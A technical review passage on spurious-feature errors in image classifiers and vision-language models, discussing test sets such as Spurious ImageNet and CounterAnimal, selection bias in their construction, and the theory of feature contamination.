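A photograph entered Spurious ImageNet only if at least two of four classifiers mislabeled it. The four were the adversarially trained ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B. This rule ensures that the photographs are useful for studying errors, but it also guarantees that the four classifiers' average error rate is at least 50 percent. The test set therefore doesn't measure how often a classifier would mislabel a feeder in someone's garden.

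The rule doesn't guarantee errors by other classifiers. MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, measured how often four networks gave the triggered label on six parts of the test set. Only the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had helped to choose the photographs. The table gives the results for four of the labels and the average for all six, in percent:

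| Classifier | Hummingbird | Freight car | Flagpole | Koala | Average of six labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 93 | 99 | 100 | 48 | 84 |
| ResNet-50, first version | 60 | 73 | 95 | 48 | 65 |
| ResNet-50, second version | 37 | 89 | 97 | 51 | 69 |
| ViT-B | 33 | 83 | 97 | 39 | 58 |

The other three networks still made the error on most of the photographs, so the features aren't specific to the classifiers used to select them. But their rates were 15 to 26 points lower, and the rates would probably be lower still on photographs not selected for misleading a classifier.

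In a small check without this selection, Neuhaus and colleagues gathered ten photographs each of feeders, buildings by canals and American flags, without using any classifier's predictions. The adversarially trained network labelled 6 of the feeders "hummingbird", 8 of the canal scenes "gondola" and 7 of the flags "flagpole", or 21 of 30 in total, so selection did not create the effect. However, the check covers only three labels already known to be affected and the network with the lowest score in the main comparison.

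Selection can also distort comparisons between classifiers, because it puts the four networks used to choose the photographs at a disadvantage, along with others that make similar mistakes. The disadvantage of having been used for selection seems small. ConvNeXt-B, which was one of the four, scored 0.802, and the larger ConvNeXt-L, which wasn't, scored 0.803. A second adversarially trained ResNet-50, from Singla and Feizi's work, scored 0.651, close to the 0.630 of the one used for selection. That network's low score therefore has more to do with its type than with its role in the selection.

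A bias in favour of whole families of networks is harder to rule out, because all four networks used to select the test set are convolutional. An object that misleads transformers but not convolutional networks would not have been included, which might make transformers look better than they are. Even so, Neuhaus and colleagues found no strong advantage for transformers. Small differences between the two families on this test don't mean much, but the difference between 0.63 and 0.95 is too large to dismiss.

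The remedy is to find photographs by searching for "bird feeder", have people remove any that show a hummingbird, and only then run the classifiers. This takes more work per error found, because many of the photographs will not mislead any of the classifiers.

MaungMaung and colleagues generated new misleading pictures by adapting an image generator with six photographs per label that had misled all four of their networks. The new pictures usually triggered the label more often than the originals. For "hummingbird", the rate for ViT-B rose from 33 to 98 percent. Because these photographs had already misled the same four networks, the result shows that the generator can reproduce the trigger, but it doesn't show how common the trigger is.

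Their informal experiments suggest what triggers the label. A red flower produced "hummingbird", but changing the flower's colour changed the answer. Redness alone was not enough, since a backpack in the style of the red flower didn't produce the label. When they placed the flower in a clearly visible new scene, such as a market, it misled at most one network. An object that can trigger a label on its own may therefore stop doing so when other things are in the picture.

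### Isolating an object or adding noise

Salient ImageNet tests dependence on irrelevant features without removing the object. Singla and Feizi used their network's features to mark which regions of a photograph contained core features and which contained spurious ones. They added random noise to one kind of region and measured how much accuracy fell.

Their clearest example is "drake", the label for a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4 percent of the test photographs correctly. Adding noise to spurious regions such as the water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding it to core regions such as the duck's head lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. For 34 of the 93 labels with a spurious feature, noise on at least one spurious feature did more harm than noise on some core feature, by a margin of at least 20 percent.

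The noise test measures whether the classifier needs a feature to recognise a class, and Spurious ImageNet measures whether the feature alone is enough to trigger the label, so their results can differ. A classifier may recognise hummingbirds without a feeder and still label an empty feeder "hummingbird". Noise on the feeder would then hardly affect its accuracy. Another classifier may need clear water to recognise a drake but never label an empty pond "drake". Noise on the water would then cause many errors, although water would not be harmful in the sense used here.

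This difference helps to explain why the two projects found different features. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extends Salient ImageNet to all 1,000 labels and lists 630 spurious features in 357 labels, about twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues. Its crowd workers only had to judge whether a feature lay outside the main object, not whether it triggered the label alone. Yet Salient ImageNet lists no spurious features for 46 of the 100 labels in Spurious ImageNet, so neither list is close to complete.

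Majority votes also produced some inconsistent judgements. For the label "groom", four of the top five features responded to nearly the same photographs, but the workers judged three of these features spurious and one core.

Singla and colleagues also found that the same feature can be relevant to one label and irrelevant to another. One feature that seems to respond to mountains is core for "volcano" and "valley", but spurious for "ski", "marmot" and "alpine ibex". A network that stopped responding to mountains would classify marmots better but volcanoes worse.

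The original noise test had a measurement problem. Singla and Feizi concluded that four standard networks were about equally sensitive to noise on core and spurious regions, but they measured the two effects on different sets of photographs, and the marked regions sometimes overlapped. A region marked as background could cover much of the animal. In the later paper, Singla and colleagues used the same photographs for both measurements, enlarged the core regions to cover more of the object, and counted everything else as spurious. They also adopted the formula for relative foreground sensitivity given earlier.

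On this measure, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23. Both values are positive, so noise on the object did more harm on average than noise on its surroundings, as it should. On Spurious ImageNet, by contrast, the two families did about equally well. Transformers may depend more on undisturbed surroundings but be no more likely to mistake a feeder for a bird. Adversarial training didn't help on either test. It lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, and the two adversarially trained networks had the lowest scores on Spurious ImageNet.

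In follow-up work, Moayeri and colleagues used Salient ImageNet to choose the labels for Hard ImageNet, a test set of objects with strong spurious cues. Neuhaus and colleagues followed up their project with SpuFix, which removes a harmful feature's positive contribution from the score.

### Newer models that can answer "no"

A vision-language model doesn't have to choose from 1,000 labels. A tester can show it a photo of a feeder and ask whether there is a hummingbird, and "no" is an acceptable answer. If the errors on Spurious ImageNet happened only because classifiers have to pick one of the labels, they should disappear when a vision-language model is asked this way.

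They become less frequent but do not disappear. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested five models on the same 100 labels. For each label, GPT-4 suggested objects that often appear with the labelled one, and an object detector ranked photographs without the labelled object by how clearly they showed each suggestion. The researchers then asked each model whether the labelled object was present, using the 50 photographs at the top of the ranking and the 50 at the bottom:

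| Model | Wrong "yes" with the related object (%) | Wrong "yes" without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.8 | 1.9 |

Qwen3.5, from 2026, is the newest of the five and has the highest error rate, but these rates don't reliably rank the models. Hosseini and colleagues report the most misleading object for each model and label, so the models were not all tested on the same photographs. Choosing the most misleading object also inflates every rate in the middle column. Still, the researchers did not pick individual photographs for having misled a model, so these rates are more informative than those from Spurious ImageNet. In a separate test on everyday photographs, feeders made LLaVA report a bird more often than any other object did.

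Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), who also worked on *Spurious ImageNet*, searched for such errors on a much larger scale in *DASH*. They looked through a collection of billions of web images for pictures in which a model reports an object that isn't there. They covered 380 kinds of object and three models, and found more than 950,000 such pictures. When people checked a sample, the object was actually present in 5.2 percent of the pictures, and another 7.8 percent were ambiguous.

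These pictures also show how much selection can inflate an error rate. Each one misled the model used to find it, so that model's error rate is 100 percent by design. When Augustin and colleagues showed the pictures to other models, the average error rate ranged from 11 percent for Llama 3.2 to 60 percent for a model built on CLIP. They then made a smaller test from pictures that misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2, and had two people confirm that the object was absent. They ran this test on four models not used in the selection, including GPT-4o-mini, which wrongly answered "yes" for 23 percent of the pictures, and PaliGemma 2, which did so for 59 percent.

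An irrelevant object can also override an object that is clearly visible, as the feeder did with the bee. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) tested ImageNet classifiers on generated pictures that clearly show one ImageNet object together with something that has no ImageNet label. The classifier output the label of a third thing, which was not in the picture, instead of the label of the ImageNet object. The paper reports that large transformers such as ViT-L/16 make these errors too, but its pictures are selected examples, so they don't show how often the errors happen.

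Many of the triggers that Augustin and colleagues found make sense in hindsight, such as a waterfall for "dam" or sheet music for "cello". Others are harder to explain. PaliGemma reported a leopard in pictures of beads, and one of the models mistook baobab trees for sausages. A tester who only tries objects that usually appear together would not find these errors.

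## Why would a network learn a feature that does not help it?

The usual explanation is that the feature does help on the training data. If most photographs of cows show grass, a positive weight from grass to "cow" lowers the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Networks also tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, and a patch of green is simpler than the outline of a cow.

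*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines the two ideas in a small linear model. Each example has a label, +1 or −1. A core feature of strength β(c) always takes the sign of the label, and a second feature of strength β(s) takes that sign with probability α. At the start of training, each weight grows in proportion to the average of the label times the feature. For the core feature this average is β(c). For the second feature it is β(s)(2α − 1), because agreements and disagreements offset each other. The second feature's weight therefore grows faster if

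β(s)(2α − 1) > β(c)

If grass is twice as strong a feature as the cow's outline, the network learns grass faster than the outline whenever grass matches the label more than 75 percent of the time.

Networks can ignore a complicated feature even when it predicts the label perfectly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which every image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Images with one label showed a zero and a car, and images with the other showed a one and a truck. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change their answers. Larger networks and adversarial training made no difference.

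*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that, in a simple setting, a network with one hidden layer learns a shortcut before the real rule. The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and the correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ. Neither entry predicts the label alone, but a third entry matches the label in most examples. The network learns the third entry first. Once it uses that entry to classify most examples by a wide margin, those examples have little further effect on the weights, and the real rule remains mostly unlearned. The proof requires exceptions, where the third entry doesn't match the label, to become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar also have preliminary evidence that when exceptions stay at a fixed rate, the network eventually learns the rule too, in a separate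 group of neurons.

Researchers disagree about where the preference for simple features comes from. One explanation, which *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reviews, is that far more settings of the weights produce simple solutions than complicated ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that the training algorithm matters, since one idealised alternative to gradient descent learns strong and weak patterns at the same speed. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may just learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns happen to be simple. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that a network switches to a more complex feature once it has enough data for the feature's better predictions to outweigh its complexity. The complex feature may be an unreliable cue from the surroundings,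 so relying on it isn't always better.

### Features that predict nothing

All of this concerns features correlated with a label. If a feature matches the label half the time, α is 0.5 and the left side of the inequality is zero, no matter how strong or simple the feature is. Under the standard account, a network should therefore give no weight to an umbrella pasted into training images at random.

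The standard account can explain why a network shown a hummingbird beside a television answers "television", since that is also an ImageNet label. It doesn't explain an answer of "jacamar", another bird, because a television is no better evidence against hummingbirds than against jacamars.

One theory predicts that irrelevant features disappear during training. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove that a network trained on a single kind of image, such as X-rays, discards everything independent of the label if it keeps only as much information as it needs to predict that label. They acknowledge that real training may not compress information this completely.

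Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how much information about irrelevant properties remains in a network after training. They generated images of shapes with various colours and textures, and trained networks to name one of these properties while the other two varied independently. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe, a single layer of weights that predicts a property from the network's features. The probes predicted the irrelevant properties less accurately from trained networks than from untrained ones, but still better than chance.

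So training suppressed the irrelevant features without removing them. But the untrained network already responded to colour and texture, so this result doesn't show that training can add an irrelevant feature. It also doesn't show that the remaining information affects the classifier's label, since a probe can find information that the classifier doesn't use.

### Feature contamination

Zhang and colleagues argue that training adds irrelevant features, a process they call feature contamination. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input features and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Some neurons count towards label +1 and the rest towards −1.

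The mechanism needs only one core feature and one background feature. Let y be the label, c the strength of the core feature and b the strength of the background feature. The core feature enters the input as y × c, so its sign shows the label. The background feature enters as b, which is never negative in training and doesn't depend on the label. A neuron with core weight u and background weight v outputs

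max(0, u × y × c + v × b)

Consider a neuron that counts towards +1. While an example is misclassified, or classified correctly by too small a margin, gradient descent changes the weights of every neuron that is active on it, meaning every neuron with an output above zero. The changes are proportional to

change in u: y × (y × c) = c

change in v: y × b

Positive examples raise v and negative examples lower it. Averaged over all examples, the two cancel, because b has the same average for both labels. But inactive neurons don't change. If the neuron is active on a share p of the positive examples and a share q of the negative ones, and its activity is roughly unrelated to b, the average change in v is proportional to

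½ × (p − q) × (average of b)

This is zero only if the neuron is equally active for both labels or if b averages zero.

Suppose that c is always 1, that b is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the neuron happens to start with a small positive core weight and no background weight. It is then active on every positive example and no negative one, so p is 1 and q is 0. The average push on u is ½ × 1 = 0.5, and the average push on v is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. The background weight grows half as fast as the core weight, although the background does not predict the label. After some training, u might be 2 and v might be 1. The neuron's weighted sum on negative examples is then at most −2 + 1 = −1, so it is still inactive on all of them and nothing reverses the growth of v.

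Neurons that count towards −1 become active on negative examples and end up with core weight −2, but their background weight is also +1.

In a linear network, which has no cutoff at zero, every neuron responds to every example, so p and q are both 1. The pushes on v then cancel, and only the core weight grows. Zhang and colleagues proved that background weights in such a network stay close to their tiny starting values.

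The background weight lowers the training loss in the ReLU network. The network's score is 2 + b on a positive example and −(2 + b) on a negative one. The background feature strengthens the answer determined by the core feature, although it can't indicate which label is right. A larger core weight would do the same and be safer on new data, but gradient descent increases both weights.

### When the background changes

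The next table shows what happens to a positive example with these weights when the background changes but the core feature stays the same.

| Background strength | Weighted sum in the +1 neuron | Output of the +1 neuron | Output of the −1 neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows occur in training. In the third, the neuron responds more weakly. In the last, the background reduces the neuron's output to zero, so the network has no evidence for either label even though the core feature is fully present. When the core feature is weak, a weaker background can have the same effect. If the object is partly hidden and c is only 0.4, a background strength of −1 is enough, because 2 × 0.4 − 1 is negative.

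The full theory has many core and background features. The background strengths lie between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 in the shifted data. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the network's expected loss on data like the training data approaches zero as the number of features grows, while its expected loss on the shifted data does not. None of the usual explanations applies, because the background is uncorrelated with the label, the core features determine the label, and a simple linear rule could separate the two kinds of feature.

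Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with 32 core features and 32 background features. Background weights still grew when the network used any of three other smooth or bounded activation functions instead of ReLU, when it was trained with a different algorithm, and when the label depended on the core features in a non-linear way. They grew even when the network was trained to output the strengths of the core features themselves, so using the ideal features as training targets didn't prevent contamination.

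### Copying a robust network

The same idea can be tested on photographs. Zhang and colleagues took networks that cope well with distribution shift and trained new ones to copy their features. Most of these teachers were versions of CLIP, a family of models trained to match images from the web with their captions. For the ImageNet tests, the procedure was:

1. Run the ImageNet training photographs through the teacher and record its features.
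2. Give a student network the same architecture but random weights, and train it to reproduce those features on the same photographs.
3. Freeze both networks and train a linear probe on each to predict the ImageNet labels.
4. Test both on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on five shifted test sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and settings), ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch.

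If CLIP's advantage came only from a better training objective, a student given the resulting features should share most of it. In all, the experiments used six teachers and eight shifted datasets. The other three datasets were photographs from wildlife cameras, microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, and DomainNet, where the networks trained on photographs, paintings and clip art and then had to classify sketches. Scores are percentages correct, except for the wildlife cameras, where the measure also penalises false identifications and gives each species equal weight:

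| Teacher and data | Teacher, familiar data | Student, familiar data | Teacher, shifted data | Student, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-101, ImageNet | 72.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x4, ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.3 | 51.5 | 41.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x16, ImageNet | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
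| ResNet-50, wildlife cameras | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, tissue images | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, DomainNet | 87.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 64.8 |

Classifiers that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too, so Zhang and colleagues compared each network with ordinary ones that had the same accuracy on familiar data. This comparison measures effective robustness. On the ImageNet-based sets, the students closed only about half of the average gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and the teachers.

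Some of the students did not match their teachers on familiar data, although Zhang and colleagues write that they did. The ViT-B/16 student was 5.8 points behind on ImageNet, the DomainNet student was 9.1 points behind, and the wildlife student lost about a third of its teacher's score. Because these students hadn't copied their teachers well, their poor results on shifted data are weaker evidence. The four ImageNet ResNets are the best test because they stayed within 0.6 points of their teachers on familiar photographs. They fell 8 to 12 points behind on shifted ones.

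### Did the teachers just see more?

CLIP's training images include many drawings and paintings, while ImageNet has very few. A student trained on almost no drawings may fail on them because photographs give it little information about how the teacher processes drawings. This could explain the gap without feature contamination.

Zhang and colleagues rejected this explanation, citing a study that removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that most of its robustness remained. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of that study's researchers, undermines that argument. At least 6.4 percent of the supposedly cleaned collection still consisted of drawings, paintings and similar renditions. The researchers trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images and another on a random sample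 of the same size from the web. The two scored about the same on photographs, at 36.9 and 37.6 percent, but on renditions the first scored 22.0 percent and the second 40.7.

The students' losses partly fit this pattern. On average across the four ResNets, the students were 14.6 points behind their teachers on the two test sets of renditions and 7.1 points behind on the three sets of photographs. A lack of drawings could explain much of the gap on renditions, but it doesn't readily explain the gap on photographs, which comes almost entirely from ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

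However, CLIP was also trained on a much wider range of photographs than ImageNet contains, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't remove those. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that CLIP handles an unseen style of image better when its training data cover more styles, though still not as well as a model trained on similar examples.

Copying also has a more general problem, because two functions can agree on one set of inputs and differ on others. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with a sine wave and a polynomial that approximates it. The two curves can be impossible to tell apart in noisy data between −π and π, but they diverge quickly beyond that range. A student can likewise agree with its teacher on every ImageNet photograph and disagree on sketches. Feature contamination is compatible with this, since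 it is one proposal about which of the many possible functions training selects. But a gap between student and teacher would be unsurprising even if contamination never occurred.

The size of the gap also depends on what the student copies. *CLIP-RD* (2026) trains students to reproduce the relationships between images and captions in the teacher's features. On shifted versions of ImageNet, these students score 1.1 to 2.0 points higher than students trained with an earlier copying method.

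### Does it happen in deep networks?

The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, two labels and fixed output weights, while an ImageNet classifier has dozens of layers and 1,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for signs of the same process in larger networks.

The first requirement is that neurons respond to some labels much more than others. In trained ResNets and vision transformers, a typical neuron is often active for a few labels and rarely for the rest. But the later layers of an untrained ResNet-50 and all layers of an untrained transformer already show some of this asymmetry, so finding it after training is weak evidence for the theory. Better evidence comes from the students' neurons, which were considerably more selective than those of untrained networks and became less selective on shifted data, as the theory predicts.

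In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a brick-red border, unrelated to the label, to the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten labels. They trained one network on the bordered photographs and another on the originals, then generated images showing what the neurons in a late layer respond to. The images from the first network contained noticeably more red. This is the most direct evidence that a deep network learns an irrelevant feature from real photographs. However, the evidence is a visual comparison, and they did not report whether changing the border's colour would make the network misclassify anything.

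*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), which also studies small networks, trains them to judge whether two things are the same. Networks whose features changed a lot during training ignored irrelevant details, while those whose features barely changed were sensitive to them. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that feature learning causes contamination. The tasks are very different, so the results don't conflict directly, but they suggest that contamination may depend on the task. There appears to be no published replication of the copying experiment, and no direct rebuttal of the theory.

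### From the theory to a pasted television

The theory assumes that features are orthogonal, meaning that a change in one leaves the others unchanged. Zhang and colleagues assumed this partly to rule out the possibility that the network learns the background because it overlaps with the core features. They say that the results extend to overlapping features. Overlap would probably make interference more likely.

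The assumed shift is a bigger obstacle. Background strengths are positive in training and negative afterwards, which may suit a property such as brightness that can move in either direction, but doesn't suit an object. If b measures how much of a television is visible, it can't fall below zero, and in the table above a strength of zero leaves the answer correct. Measuring b relative to its training average would give an absent television a negative value, but b would then average zero in training, which would remove most of the push on the background weight.

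Pasting in a television raises b instead of lowering it. With the weights from the example, this does no harm. Let +1 stand for "hummingbird" and −1 for "jacamar", and suppose a large television has strength 5, far above anything in training. The hummingbird neuron outputs 2 + 5 = 7 and the jacamar neuron outputs −2 + 5 = 3, so the score is 4, compared with 2 without the television.

The result changes if the two labels have learned different background weights. This could happen if one label is harder to learn, so that its examples keep changing the weights for longer. Suppose the jacamar neuron has background weight 2 instead of 1. On training images of hummingbirds, b is at most 1, so the jacamar neuron's weighted sum is at most −2 + 2 = 0 and it still outputs 0. With the large television, the hummingbird neuron still outputs 7, but the jacamar neuron outputs −2 + 10 = 8, and the label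 changes to "jacamar". The gap between the two outputs would keep growing with the strength of the television, because a ReLU network becomes linear far from its training data, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains.

Zhang and colleagues did not prove this extension of the theory, but it could explain the interference that Rosenfeld and colleagues saw in object detectors, and a distractor test could check its predictions. A distractor should do little harm if it is no stronger than in training, and more harm as it gets larger. It should also do more harm if it resembles things that often appeared in training backgrounds, since a network can't learn a feature it never encountered.

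Two other mechanisms could produce similar errors. The first is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so unrelated features share neurons and interfere with each other slightly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives evidence from toy models and a ResNet-18 that this contributes to adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations designed to mislead a network. A television in a scene might interfere with a beak feature in the same way. *Incidental polysemanticity* describes the second mechanism, in which the sharing starts by accident when random starting weights make one neuron respond slightly to two features, and training then strengthens both responses.

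Comparing networks of different widths might help distinguish these explanations. Superposition should decrease if the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, but the other two mechanisms can occur even then. Feature contamination also predicts that neurons for different labels will all tend to gain positive weight on the same common background features, which is a more specific pattern than accidental sharing.

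Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on sufficiently varied data reduces the problem because the network represents irrelevant features separately from the core features, so that a linear probe can ignore them. They don't expect the irrelevant features to disappear. As preliminary evidence, they compared CLIP's ResNet-50 with a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on photographs, paintings and cartoons. A linear probe identified the style of an image with an error rate of 0.19 percent from CLIP's features and 1.02 percent from the other network's. Style was therefore slightly easier to identify from CLIP's features, although it was irrelevant to the label, yet CLIP classified 85.7 percent of sketches correctly, compared with 76.5 percent for the other network. Since CLIP's training data contain many sketches, the comparison can't show whether the separation of features caused the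 improvement.

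## Are models trained on web-scale data less sensitive?

CLIP models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, far more than ImageNet contains. Each model has two networks, one that turns images into lists of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's list is closer to its own caption's list than to the lists of other captions.

To classify an image with CLIP, a tester puts every label name into a sentence, such as "A photo of an ice bear", and compares the image with each sentence:

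similarity(k) = (u · t(k)) / (|u| × |t(k)|)

Here u is the list of numbers for the image and t(k) is the list for the sentence with label k. The classifier outputs the label k whose t(k) is most similar to u. It needs no labelled photographs, but its answers depend on the wording of the sentences as well as the image.

CLIP became known as robust because it did well on shifted versions of ImageNet, where ordinary ImageNet classifiers lose much of their accuracy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that this comparison favours CLIP, because researchers mostly designed those test sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. A model trained on other data may have different weaknesses.

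### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues therefore built a test set around the weaknesses of a CLIP model:

1. Take 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. All the animals are on ImageNet's list of labels.
2. Remove photographs that are mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, and those in which the animal is small or mostly hidden.
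3. Sort the rest by background, using 14 categories such as snow, grass, water and road.
4. Classify them with one CLIP model, and keep the animals for which its accuracy varies by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy becomes the easy group and the one with the lowest becomes the hard group.

The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs on easy backgrounds and 5,926 on hard ones. The model in step 4 was a small vision transformer, ViT-B/32, trained on 400 million web images from LAION-400M. It recognised 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 percent on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8 percent against the sky and 41.8 percent in trees. Averaged over the 45 animals, its accuracy fell from 67.1 percent on easy backgrounds to 37.0 percent on hard ones.

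That figure overestimates the model's sensitivity, because the same model was used to select the hard backgrounds. A hard group has about 130 photographs on average, which gives a standard error of about 4 points at 50 percent accuracy. The best and worst of several backgrounds can therefore easily differ by more than 5 points by chance. This may have happened with beavers. The model used for selection did 17 points worse on grass than in water, but a ViT-B/16 trained on the same images did 9 points better on grass.

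Other CLIP models, which give a fairer estimate, lost 9 to 24 points of accuracy in the main comparison. One model that takes larger images lost only 6.6 points, or 4.2 when the researchers averaged 80 differently worded sentences for each label.

The extra sentences also reduced the fall for the model used for selection, from 30.2 to 23.5 points. Wang and colleagues infer that their procedure had mainly fitted the wording of the sentence, not the particular model. But the other three ViT-B/32 models also improved, by 3 to 5 points, and the model used for selection still had the largest fall of the four, so the procedure probably fitted both the wording and the model.

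### Model size, data size and data quality

The fall was smaller for larger models. Among models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about 2 billion images, it was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16, 16.0 for the larger ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest. The next table compares training data for two sizes of model. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are collections of web images strictly filtered for quality.

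| Training data | ViT-B/16, fall (points) | ViT-L/14, easy (%) | ViT-L/14, hard (%) | ViT-L/14, fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.9 | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B | 20.0 | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's own data | 16.5 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| DataComp-1B | 16.1 | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| DFN-2B | 14.4 | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 |

Training on five times as much LAION data reduced the fall by only 1 or 2 points. Filtering the data made more difference. The fall was nearly 6 points smaller with DFN-2B, which is filtered, than with LAION-2B, which is about the same size.

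A smaller fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model depends less on the background. In every row of the table, ViT-L/14 makes about twice as many errors on the hard photographs as on the easy ones. Its error rate rises from 17.8 to 33.7 percent with LAION-2B, and from 10.7 to 20.1 percent with DataComp-1B. The second model makes fewer errors to begin with, so its accuracy falls by fewer points when they double. Wang and colleagues tried to account for this by also comparing effective robustness, with the easy photographs as the familiar data, and still found a benefit from larger models and better data. The comparison depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of error rates, and the photographs without backgrounds, discussed below, provide better evidence.

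The small effect of data size is less surprising if a larger sample of the web contains the same correlations. If most captioned pictures of ice bears show snow, collecting more of them won't separate the two. Wang and colleagues proved that training on captions doesn't prevent a model from learning such a correlation, at least in a simplified linear version of CLIP with two labels. One feature represents the object, and another represents the background, which matches the object in a share p of the training pairs. In their result, the object moves the average score towards the correct label by

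1 + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the object feature. The background moves it by

2μp − 1

where μ is the strength of the background feature. This second movement is towards the correct label if the background matches and away from it if not.

Suppose σ² is 1, μ is 2 and p is close to 1. The object then adds 2 to the average score. The background adds 3 if it matches the object and subtracts 3 if it conflicts, so the average is 5 or −1. If the background feature has a variance of 0.25, the standard deviation of the score is 2.5, and the model is right about 98 percent of the time when the background matches and 34 percent when it conflicts. The proof assumes a strong background feature and an almost perfect correlation, so we can't use it to predict how large the effect will be in a real CLIP model.

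Captions that name the background might help, because they give the model separate words for the animal and the snow. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP models on images of objects against coloured backgrounds. Each of the nine kinds of object appeared against one particular colour 80 percent of the time. Models trained with captions were no more robust than models trained the ordinary way with labels, even when the captions named the colour.

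### Are ImageNet classifiers more robust?

On CounterAnimal, accuracy generally fell less for ImageNet classifiers than for CLIP models. ResNet-50 lost 15.4 points, and ConvNeXt-L lost 7.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to the spurious features in this test set. The limit to this test set is important because its contents were selected using a CLIP model's errors.

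Suppose two classifiers both score 80 percent on most backgrounds and 50 percent on a few, but the few differ between them. If a tester uses the first classifier's worst backgrounds, the first will score 50 percent and the second about 80. Using the second classifier's worst backgrounds would reverse the ranking. Spurious ImageNet has a similar problem because it includes only photographs that misled classifiers from one family of networks.

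Wang and colleagues selected the photographs this way to find the spurious features that CLIP learns, as earlier test sets had done for ImageNet classifiers. They argue that the hard backgrounds are not specific to one model, since other CLIP models have trouble with them too. They also searched LAION-5B, a web collection related to the ones above, and counted the backgrounds among the closest matches for each animal's name. For 36 of the 44 animals they list, the easy background was more common than the hard one. Ice bears, for example, appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. But many of the counts are very small, and arctic foxes appeared on grass slightly more often than on snow.

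The most informative check was to repeat the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of the CLIP model. Some of the hard backgrounds changed. For ostriches, the hard background was water in the original set and rock in the new one. The falls in accuracy, in points, were:

| Classifier | Backgrounds selected with CLIP | Backgrounds selected with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used for the first selection) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
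| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (used for the second selection) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 7.7 | 12.7 |

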